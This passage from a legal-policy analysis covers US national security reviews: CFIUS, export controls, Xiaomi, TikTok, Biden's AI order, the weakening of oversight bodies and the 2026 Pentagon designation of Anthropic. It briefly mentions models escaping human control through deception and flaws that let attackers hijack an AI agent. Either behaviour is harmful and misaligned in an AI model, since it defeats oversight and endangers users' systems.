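Ralls sued, and in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in its favour. The judges accepted that they could not review the President's decision, but held that they could review whether the procedure leading to it was constitutional, because Congress had not clearly barred them from doing so. Ralls had lost property worth about $6 million, so the government should have told it what was planned, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

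The government argued that Ralls had already been heard in the meetings and the written notice. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could not rebut a case it had never seen, and called the failure to disclose it "a clear constitutional violation". The court acknowledged that a better procedure might not have changed the President's mind. It also let Ralls challenge the committee's own order, which had lasted only about two months before the President replaced it, because orders that short would otherwise expire before a court could review them.

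Ralls won access to the evidence but didn't get its wind farms back. According to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, the lower court then told the committee to hand over the unclassified material, take a written reply and send the President an updated recommendation. The committee produced 3,487 pages in November 2014, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. A version of that article on Mondaq includes a reminder to investors that the lawsuit had not changed the order to sell. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

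The ruling still lets the government withhold classified evidence, so an agency that classifies most of its file may have little to disclose. Akin Gump's *Court Orders CFIUS to Increase Transparency but Rejects Review of Presidential Determination* listed as another open question whether executive privilege, which protects a president's internal advice, could also shield some of the unclassified material. The government had raised that argument only at the hearing. Ralls already owned the projects when the government acted, and a company still waiting for permission may find it harder to show that officials have taken anything from it.

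### Export licensing without the APA

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter needs a licence if BIS controls the technology for the destination country, if the customer is on BIS's Entity List of foreign organisations, or if the exporter knows of a forbidden use, such as building missiles. To add a foreign company to the Entity List, officials must have "specific and articulable facts" that give them "reasonable cause to believe" it is or may become involved in activities against American security or foreign policy. Four departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, vote on changes to the list. A majority can add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

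BIS publishes new Entity List names with a brief explanation. When it intends to refuse a licence, it gives the exporter its reasons as far as secrecy allows, and the exporter has 20 days to respond. BIS sends an is-informed letter only to the company concerned.

A single sentence in the U.S. Code exempts BIS's functions under the Act from the APA's sections on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. The exceptions mainly concern penalties. BIS must offer a hearing before it fines someone for breaking the rules, but not before it writes a rule or requires a licence.

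Congress had first excluded export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act decades earlier. The Export Administration Act of 1979 contained a similar exemption, although the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) shows that Congress also wanted public participation in the regulations "to the extent practicable". A chapter published by the National Academies noted that no other major export control statute shielded the Commerce Department's decisions in this way. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, addressed the problem in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), but Congress enacted the exemption again in 2018.

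Despite the exemption, a company can still bring constitutional claims alleging a prior restraint, as Daniel Bernstein did, unfair procedure or retaliation. It can also argue that BIS acted entirely outside its authority under the statute. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the older law's bar on judicial review partly because these claims remained possible.

A claim that BIS exceeded its statutory authority is hard to win. BIS put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that the Act didn't allow a listing for human rights abuses. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing, because a company in this position must show that the agency plainly violated a clear command in the statute. If the APA had applied, Esquel could also have challenged the evidence for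 the accusation.

In 2025 the State Department claimed that all control of cross-border trade is a foreign affairs function, and so exempt from the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The claim makes little immediate difference to the Bureau of Industry and Security, as a former official told Export Compliance Daily (*Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*, 2025). A trade lawyer suggested in the same article that a judge might ignore the Secretary of State's opinion and decide the question independently.

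### The 2019 order on communications technology

In May 2019 President Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign communications technology. The order lets the Commerce Secretary stop Americans from buying or using foreign hardware, software and services.

The order applies to suppliers that a "foreign adversary" owns or controls, or that are under its "jurisdiction or direction", which includes every company based in China. The Secretary must also find a danger, such as an "undue risk" of sabotage or an "unacceptable risk" to national security. Under Commerce's rules, a company normally receives a written initial decision with reasons and has 30 days to reply or offer a remedy. Commerce aims to finish within 180 days.

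The order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Unlike export controls, actions under IEEPA have no exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so a company can ask a court whether the decision was arbitrary. But the government can show the judge classified evidence that the company never sees.

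Commerce first banned a particular company's products under the order in June 2024, when it prohibited sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian firm. It had good reason to worry, since antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer. But the five-year wait suggests that officials did not always need the power urgently. The Pentagon's supply chain risk designations rest on other statutes.

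Congress also barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate the exchange of "informational materials", such as films and publications. In August 2020 Trump relied on the same emergency to prohibit dealings with the owner of TikTok, the Chinese-run video app. Federal courts blocked these prohibitions before they took effect because IEEPA did not allow them.

### A two-page memo on Xiaomi

A 1998 law required the Defense Secretary to publish a list of "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The list was to cover companies that the Chinese military or a government ministry owned, controlled or was "affiliated with", and companies owned or controlled by firms affiliated with the defence industry. The Pentagon published no list for about 20 years, then named 35 companies between June and December 2020. That November, Trump forbade Americans to invest in listed companies,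 and he later gave existing investors a year to sell.

On January 14, 2021, six days before Trump left office, the Pentagon added Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, to its list of "Communist Chinese military companies". It gave no explanation. Xiaomi's shares fell by 9.5%, reducing its market value by about $10 billion, and a large European customer cancelled a planned partnership.

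Xiaomi had to sue to learn why the Pentagon had designated it a Chinese military company. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras examined the two-page memo behind the decision, which misquoted the statute. The Pentagon had relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report: the company was investing in 5G and AI, and its chief executive had won a Chinese government award for "Outstanding Builders of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including makers of infant formula and chilli sauce.

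Contreras began from the usual rule that judges defer more to agencies in national security cases. He still suspended the investment ban three days before it was due to begin, finding that Xiaomi would probably win on three grounds:

1. The memo stated two facts and a conclusion, with no reasoning to connect them.
2. "Affiliated" meant effective control or common ownership. The Pentagon wanted it to cover companies with a "common purpose", but its own regulations used the narrower meaning.
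3. The evidence was too thin for a reasonable person to accept. On the Pentagon's logic, any Chinese company working on technology with a military use could go on the list.

The government's lawyers conceded they could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had passed to the Chinese state. The judge was "somewhat skeptical" that serious security interests were at stake.

Contreras did not decide whether the lack of notice also violated due process, though he thought Xiaomi had raised serious concerns. His ruling was preliminary, and the new administration agreed to drop the designation that May instead of appealing. He also granted an injunction to a second company in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021). By then Congress had passed a replacement for the 1998 provision, with broader criteria. In 2025 another judge of the same court, working from a fuller Pentagon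 record, upheld the listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors, and the drone maker DJI under the newer law.

### TikTok and the limits of secret evidence

TikTok had about 170 million American users. Its parent company, ByteDance, operated in China, where the law required it to help with intelligence work and give the Chinese government access to its data. After the courts blocked Trump's 2020 prohibitions, American officials negotiated with ByteDance in 2021 and 2022 but decided its offer didn't reduce the risk enough.

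In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and gave it 270 days to separate from its Chinese owner. If it did not, companies could no longer distribute or host it in the United States. Before the law can apply to other apps, the President must give public notice and report on the threat.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a week after hearing the case. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The Court used intermediate scrutiny because the government's main concern was the collection of personal data, not what people said on the app. This test requires a law to serve an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

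TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand Americans' data from the company and had better ways to get it. The government had not shown that China had yet obtained such data through ByteDance. The justices said they owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions in a field where information is hard to obtain and harm is hard to measure. They asked only whether Congress's fear was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and concluded that it was, given China's long record of collecting data on Americans.

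That standard is generous, but the Supreme Court applied it to a statute that both parties had supported after years of investigation, and did not say that one agency acting alone would deserve as much trust. The Court warned that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate analysis. It also did not rely on the government's second argument, that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. Justice Sotomayor would have held plainly that the First Amendment applied.

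The government had also given the courts classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read. The justices decided the case on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that secret evidence raised "obvious constitutional concerns", and suggested that Congress might consider a fair way to handle it. So the Court has not settled whether judges may uphold a restriction on a company based on evidence its lawyers cannot read.

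TikTok went offline that weekend and quickly returned, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts. The law allowed one conditional extension of up to 90 days. Trump, back in office, repeatedly postponed enforcement, treating a deadline set by Congress as a matter for his own discretion.

### Are these agencies ordinary regulators?

Eichensehr and Hwang call the spread of these reviews "national security creep". In 2021 the Biden administration declared that "economic security is national security", and the first Trump administration had said much the same. If officials can treat almost any economic question as a security question, the term "national security" no longer limits them much. Companies also can't protect themselves with better contracts, as they usually would, when they don't know whether the government will undo a deal after it closes.

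Eichensehr and Hwang expect this to put pressure on judges. Courts could keep deferring to every security claim, scrutinize all of them more strictly, or defer less when the concern is mainly economic. Eichensehr and Hwang saw some early signs of a shift away from traditional deference. The Xiaomi ruling is consistent with that shift, but one preliminary decision on an unusually poor record is weak evidence of a trend.

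Chachko (2020) writes in *Administrative National Security* that presidents used to act mainly against countries, but that agencies now often impose measures on named people and companies, within a broad framework from Congress or the President. She regards this as a form of adjudication, the work ordinary agencies do when they apply a rule to one case. If she is right, courts have more reason to review these measures firmly, because they know how to judge whether an agency has treated one company fairly. Donohue thinks judges are already moving this way and expects the APA to cover more security decisions.

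Others are less sure that the courts or Congress will follow. *Delegating National Security* observes that even the scholars and justices who most want to limit the power Congress gives to agencies make an exception for national security. It argues that this exception defeats their purpose. Ingber's *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* describes a dispute over whether security officials are an unaccountable "deep state" or a useful check on presidents.

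Defenders of broad discretion reply that these decisions are narrow, expert and urgent. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in *Chevronizing Foreign Relations Law* (2007) that the executive branch understands foreign affairs better than judges do and can adjust faster when circumstances change. In the TikTok case, Gorsuch quoted a 1948 opinion that such judgements involve "large elements of prophecy". The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *CFIUS* praises the investment committee's wider reach since 2018 as a way to protect infrastructure, data and new technology. Once a sale goes through, a later remedy may not work, because a buyer who has copied the technology can't give it back.

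Speed is the best of these arguments, but it doesn't justify withholding reasons for long. The investment committee works to deadlines of weeks, which usually leaves time to show a company the unclassified evidence. Officials' expertise deserves deference when they have used it, as they had after years of work on TikTok. The file on Xiaomi contained almost no sign of expertise, and nobody outside the government would have known that if a judge hadn't been able to ask for the file. The decisions aren't always narrow either, since the TikTok law affected 170 million users.

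Xiaomi won under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted a company's exports based on an equally poor memo, the company couldn't use any of the three arguments in the same form.

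## The first AI safeguards and the weakening of watchdogs, 2023 to early 2026

Congress wrote none of these powers with AI models in mind. President Biden made the first serious federal attempt to oversee such models in October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order was mostly meant to gather information. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government what they were building, and a civilian office would test some of the models if the developers agreed. President Trump repealed the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The same week, he began dismissing officials who oversaw the security agencies' conduct.

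### A duty to report

Biden's order covered "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a developer adjusts in training, and performed well at seriously dangerous tasks. The tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop customers from misusing it.

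Nobody can be sure before training a model what it will be able to do, so the order also set a temporary threshold based on computing power. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the model's safety test results. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. But the threshold was public, so developers could tell whether it applied to them, whereas the one in Trump's 2026 order is classified.

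Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry to meet defence needs and collect information about what it can produce. Critics, including many Republicans, objected that Congress had meant the law for shortages of goods such as steel or medical supplies. They had a point about its history, but Biden used only the power to gather information, and developers didn't need permission to train or release anything. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it never issued a final version. No court decided whether the Act authorized the duty.

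### Testing by a civilian institute

The Commerce Department put its new AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the civilian standards agency that had worked uneasily with the NSA on encryption. After signing its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, the institute joined its British counterpart in testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The two institutes published summaries of what they found, although the agreements didn't require it.

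In October 2024, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) gave the institute a more formal role. The institute became developers' main government contact for voluntary testing. It also led the unclassified tests, which covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own, while the Energy Department handled nuclear risks. Where appropriate, testers also had to consider risks to civil liberties, including privacy and freedom of expression.

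The memorandum also gave the NSA 120 days to develop a fast, classified way of testing how much a model could help with hacking, so the idea that the NSA should examine commercial models predates Trump's order. Under Biden, however, a civilian body dealt with the developers, and the NSA's results didn't put a model into a special category. Congress had divided computer security between NIST and the NSA in a similar way in 1987.

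### Rules for the agencies' own AI

The memorandum also covered the security agencies' own use of AI. Biden's budget office had written rules for civilian agencies in March 2024 but exempted national security systems. The White House published a framework for those systems alongside the memorandum.

The framework banned a few uses of AI outright. Agencies couldn't use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. AI couldn't make the final decision on anyone's immigration status, and a human had to stay involved in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of the bans added little, such as the one on using AI to suppress free speech unlawfully, which was already illegal. The word "solely" also allowed an agency to track a protester if it could name a second reason,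 as the FBI usually could in the years of COINTELPRO.

Agencies could put AI to "high-impact" uses if they took precautions. A use was high-impact if the AI's output would be a main basis for a decision that carried significant risks to rights, safety or national security. Examples included recognising a face in real time so that police or soldiers could act, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist.

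Before using such a system, an agency had to write down its purpose, its expected benefits and risks, and the quality of its data. It then had to test the system in realistic conditions and have people who hadn't built it review it. Once the system was running, the agency had to train the operators, keep humans responsible for the decisions, watch for errors and discrimination, and give staff a way to report misuse. The agency also had to list its high-impact uses every year.

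An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these precautions for a particular system by explaining in writing that the precaution would itself increase the risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the policy left national security agencies to police themselves. The officer who granted the waiver worked for the agency that wanted the system, and the public was unlikely to hear about waivers for classified tools.

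Waivers can be reasonable, since an agency looking for a hostage may need a tool before anyone has finished testing it. A written waiver also leaves a record, unlike the MINARET reports that NSA staff kept out of the numbered files. But the record is useful only if someone outside the programme can read it and feels free to criticise what it shows.

### From the safety institute to CAISI

Trump's repeal of Biden's order ended the reporting duty. The national security memorandum stayed in force, at least formally, until he repealed it in June 2026.

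In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He kept the voluntary testing but no longer listed civil liberties among the center's concerns. He told CAISI to concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and also to examine foreign models and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

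The testing itself seems to have continued fairly well. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them could, about half the time, take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements, which gave CAISI access to models from more leading companies than the institute had under Biden.

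### The privacy board loses its quorum

On January 21, 2025, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of PCLOB, and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* notes that Trump had nominated both men in his first term. They refused to resign, and Trump dismissed them. EPIC (2025) reported that the board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, had also lost her post, which left Beth Williams, a Republican who served part-time, as the only remaining member.

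The board needs three members to conduct business. LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that one member could not issue the board's reports or guidance. Williams has continued some of the board's other work. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, this included a discussion with a European commissioner about the board's role in protecting personal data that companies send from Europe to the United States.

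LeBlanc and Felten sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, alleging that the dismissals were meant only to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. The case, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, went to Reggie Walton, the judge who had rebuked the NSA over its phone records programme in 2009. In May 2025, he ruled for the two men and ordered the government to restore them to the board.

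The statute didn't expressly limit the president's power to remove members. Walton inferred a limit from the board's design as a nonpartisan group of experts and its job of reviewing the executive branch. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that without such a limit, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee".

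Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order. The judges thought the government would probably win, because senior officials normally serve at the president's pleasure unless a statute clearly says otherwise. MLex's *DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal protections* (2025) describes how the Justice Department developed this argument in its appeal. The department found it implausible that Congress had protected the members from removal when it rewrote the board's statute in 2007. But the rewrite also supports the opposite reading, because Congress deleted a line stating that members served at the president's pleasure.

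Twenty states supported the government, and a group of Members of Congress (2025) supported the dismissed men. That October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

The delay has hurt the board more than either ruling has. Even under Walton's order, Felten could have stayed only until January 29, 2026. LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028, but even if he wins, he and Williams will be one member short of a quorum. The board can't vote again until Trump nominates someone and the Senate confirms them.

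### Inspectors general and internal offices

On the night of January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Pentagon and the State Department. A 2022 law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate them, because he could give notice and fire them again a month later.

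The dismissals didn't stop serious work everywhere. The inspectors' offices kept their staff and audit powers. Trump didn't dismiss Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, who moved to the Federal Reserve that June. His former office published its review of the FBI's Section 702 searches later that year.

The Department of Homeland Security announced in March 2025 that it was abolishing its civil rights office, which Margo Schlanger had once run, and dismissing nearly all of its roughly 150 staff. A spokeswoman called the office and two similar ones "internal adversaries" that slowed the department down. An office that investigates complaints against its own department inevitably causes some friction, and Congress had created this one by statute. After civil rights groups sued, the department said it would continue the work the law required, and it kept the office open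 with a far smaller staff.

In March 2025, FBI staff heard about a reorganisation that in effect closed the office auditing searches for Americans' communications and moved its work to the Bureau's inspection division. The Justice Department's own duty to audit these searches was also due to expire, so two checks on them weakened in little more than a year.

### New leaders at the NSA, fewer people at CISA

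Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and Haugh's civilian deputy, Wendy Noble, lost her post too. The administration gave no public reason. Laura Loomer, an activist who had met Trump the day before, said she had urged him to remove them for disloyalty. The agency's general counsel, April Doss, lost her job in July after similar criticism online. An acting director ran the agency until the Senate confirmed General Joshua Rudd in March 2026.

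The Brennan Center called this a politically motivated purge that could make it harder for the NSA to coordinate AI testing. No law has ever protected NSA directors from dismissal, and presidents need to trust their spy chiefs. But the director now also has to judge commercial AI models, and a director who has seen a predecessor fired over alleged disloyalty may find it hard to decide in favour of a company the president dislikes.

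CISA is short of staff. The Brennan Center reported in June 2026 that it had lost a third of its workforce under Trump, and that the administration had pushed out almost every top career official. CISA had also had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump's return, and the White House wanted to take another $700 million from its budget. With fewer experts, civilian agencies are less likely to be able to tell when the NSA has overstated a model's danger or missed one.

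| Body | Change since January 2025 | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| PCLOB | Lost three of its four members | Publish staff reports, but not vote as a board |
| Inspectors general | About 17 dismissed at once | Audit, demand documents and report to Congress |
| Homeland Security civil rights office | Lost nearly all its staff | Handle complaints with a small team |
| FBI audit office | Closed | Nothing; the inspection division has its work |
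| CISA | Lost about a third of its staff | Defend networks and help with testing |
| CAISI | New name, narrower aims | Test models if their developers agree |

The intelligence committees in Congress and the surveillance court kept their powers. The inspectors general at Commerce and the Pentagon are probably the most useful remaining watchdogs for AI vetting, because they can open an audit without waiting for a complaint or a lawsuit. The PCLOB could have done little about AI vetting even with all its seats filled, because its remit is counterterrorism.

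### Who may fire a watchdog?

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president but doesn't specify when he may fire the officials who help him use it. In *Myers*, a 1926 case about a postmaster, the Supreme Court held that the president could remove executive officials without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, from being fired without cause. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was more like that of a court or legislature than that of an executive agency. Congress set up many other agencies on the same model.

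Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Six Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and takes them to court. In his view, all of this is executive power, so the president must be able to remove the commissioners at will.

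Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues dissented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), they argued that the Constitution does not specifically address removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct history. The dissenters found it hard to see why the Federal Reserve should be an exception.

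*Slaughter* doesn't necessarily decide the PCLOB case. Roberts left open the possibility that some offices have no executive power, and PCLOB has a stronger claim than most to be one of them. It can't make rules, fine anyone or bring a case, and its members mainly read files and write reports. The Congressional Research Service quotes Roberts as writing that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", which PCLOB never does.

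But the exception may be small. Roberts's examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit had already let Trump fire a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. Michigan Public's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory* (2025) reports that two of the three judges thought this board wielded significant executive power. PCLOB, however, can only give advice, while that board can order an agency to reinstate an employee.

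The wording of the statute is probably a bigger obstacle for LeBlanc than the Constitution. Even if the Constitution allows Congress to protect PCLOB's members from removal, a court must still find that Congress did so. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence to the statute, but Trump would have strong reason to veto it.

On November 13, 2026, the Brennan Center was still urging the D.C. Circuit to rule for the dismissed members (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). Four days later, a panel of that court considered the removal of members from two little-known government boards in light of *Slaughter* (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

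*Slaughter* didn't decide whether a president can directly fire lower-level officials appointed by the head of a department. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes the next dispute, a case about two immigration judges that an appeals court was due to consider in the fall of 2026. If the government wins a broad ruling, the career lawyers and auditors who write critical reviews inside the agencies could lose some of their protection too.

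### Accountability and honest review

Roberts's case for presidential control rests on democracy as well as the text of the Constitution. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Voters can punish a president, but not a commissioner, at the next election. The majority also doubted that independent officials are independent, because they often become more obedient to Congress.

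This argument is strong when applied to officials who make decisions. If the government wrongly blocks an AI model, or clears one that criminals then use to shut down hospitals, the public should know whom to blame. A president who has to answer for the decision has a fair claim to choose who makes it.

The argument is much weaker for people who only review those decisions. Voters can hold a president responsible only for what they know about, and they often depend on a watchdog to learn about a classified programme. In 2014, for example, PCLOB contradicted what officials had told the public about the value of the NSA's phone records. A president who can dismiss the reviewers has some control over the evidence voters would use to judge him.

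Political constraints on presidents, as well as legal protection, help keep watchdogs honest. Presidents have always been able to remove inspectors general without proving misconduct, but Glenn Fine and Michael Horowitz still wrote reports that embarrassed the FBI. They could do so partly because firing an inspector general was politically risky. Trump's dismissals in January 2025 suggest that the risk is now much lower, and Reyes's ruling showed that a president can break the notice law without having to take anyone back.

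A watchdog whose members the president can fire at will can keep its staff, security clearances and access to files, but its members can no longer be sure of keeping their jobs if they criticise him. This also makes its favourable findings less convincing, as happened with PCLOB in April 2026, when its staff published a report that praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might be missing threats by searching for Americans too rarely. The staff relied on a policy for periods without a quorum, which the full board had adopted in October 2024.

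Other officials shared that worry, but Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) records how little trust the report earned. An ACLU lawyer said that it "should not be taken seriously", and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report", after Williams, the board's only remaining member. In 2023, by contrast, readers could compare the views of the board's three Democrats with those of its two Republicans.

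PCLOB's quorum rule made the damage worse, because a president can stop the board from acting by firing enough members and nominating nobody. Letting a single member act for the board would remove that weakness, but it would also let a president keep only the member he agrees with. Although quorum rules help the president against a watchdog, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use them to restrain agencies under presidential control, since the Senate could stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members.

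## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, from February 2026

In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. Within a week the government had told every federal agency to drop the company and had formally named it a threat to national security. Because many internal watchdogs had been dismissed or were short of staff, it fell mostly to judges to check the Pentagon's use of procurement security laws against Anthropic. The company sued in two courts, winning on nearly everything in one and losing to the Pentagon in the other.

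### Two contract terms

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic offered national security users a version called Claude Gov on looser terms than the public gets. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the software itself would choose a target and launch the strike.

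The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. He argued that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons on its own. He negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

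Both sides also argued in public. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract. That month, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act would have meant declaring Anthropic essential to national security.

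Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which on its face covered work unrelated to the government.

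Agencies began to comply within hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no part in the dispute, banned the use of Claude the next day, and the Department of Veterans Affairs, also uninvolved, suspended access soon afterwards.

On Monday, March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, which Hegseth made formal the next day. Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

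### Two statutes

Hegseth used two laws at once, both of which let an official keep a supplier's products out of certain government systems, including those that come through a subcontractor. Both laws require a written finding that national security makes the exclusion necessary and that no milder step would reasonably be enough.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 defence law | 2018 procurement security law |
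| Who may use it | The Defense Secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | An agency's information technology more broadly |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the company beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where Anthropic could sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

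Congress wrote the older provision because it feared that hostile parties would slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the Pentagon must also send congressional committees a notice summarizing the risk and the basis for its decision. The notice must discuss the milder measures officials considered and why those wouldn't work.

An analysis in Just Security described the provision as a tailored power for protecting the most sensitive military systems, and argued that Hegseth's announcement went far beyond it. The provision doesn't let him exclude a company from other agencies or stop contractors from dealing with that company on unrelated work.

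The older law bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar. But the government filed its entire record publicly, and Lin reviewed the designation under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

The 2018 law normally gives a supplier more protection. Before an agency can exclude a supplier under the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, its chief acquisition and information officers must jointly recommend the exclusion, and the agency must notify the supplier of the recommendation. But Hegseth relied on an exception that lets an agency head who finds an "urgent national security interest" exclude a supplier first and let it respond afterwards.

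The Justice Department later described the designation under the older law narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to help write software for a military system. Companies that had read only Hegseth's post would reasonably have thought that these uses were banned.

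### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On August 27 Lin gave Anthropic a final judgment on almost all its claims.

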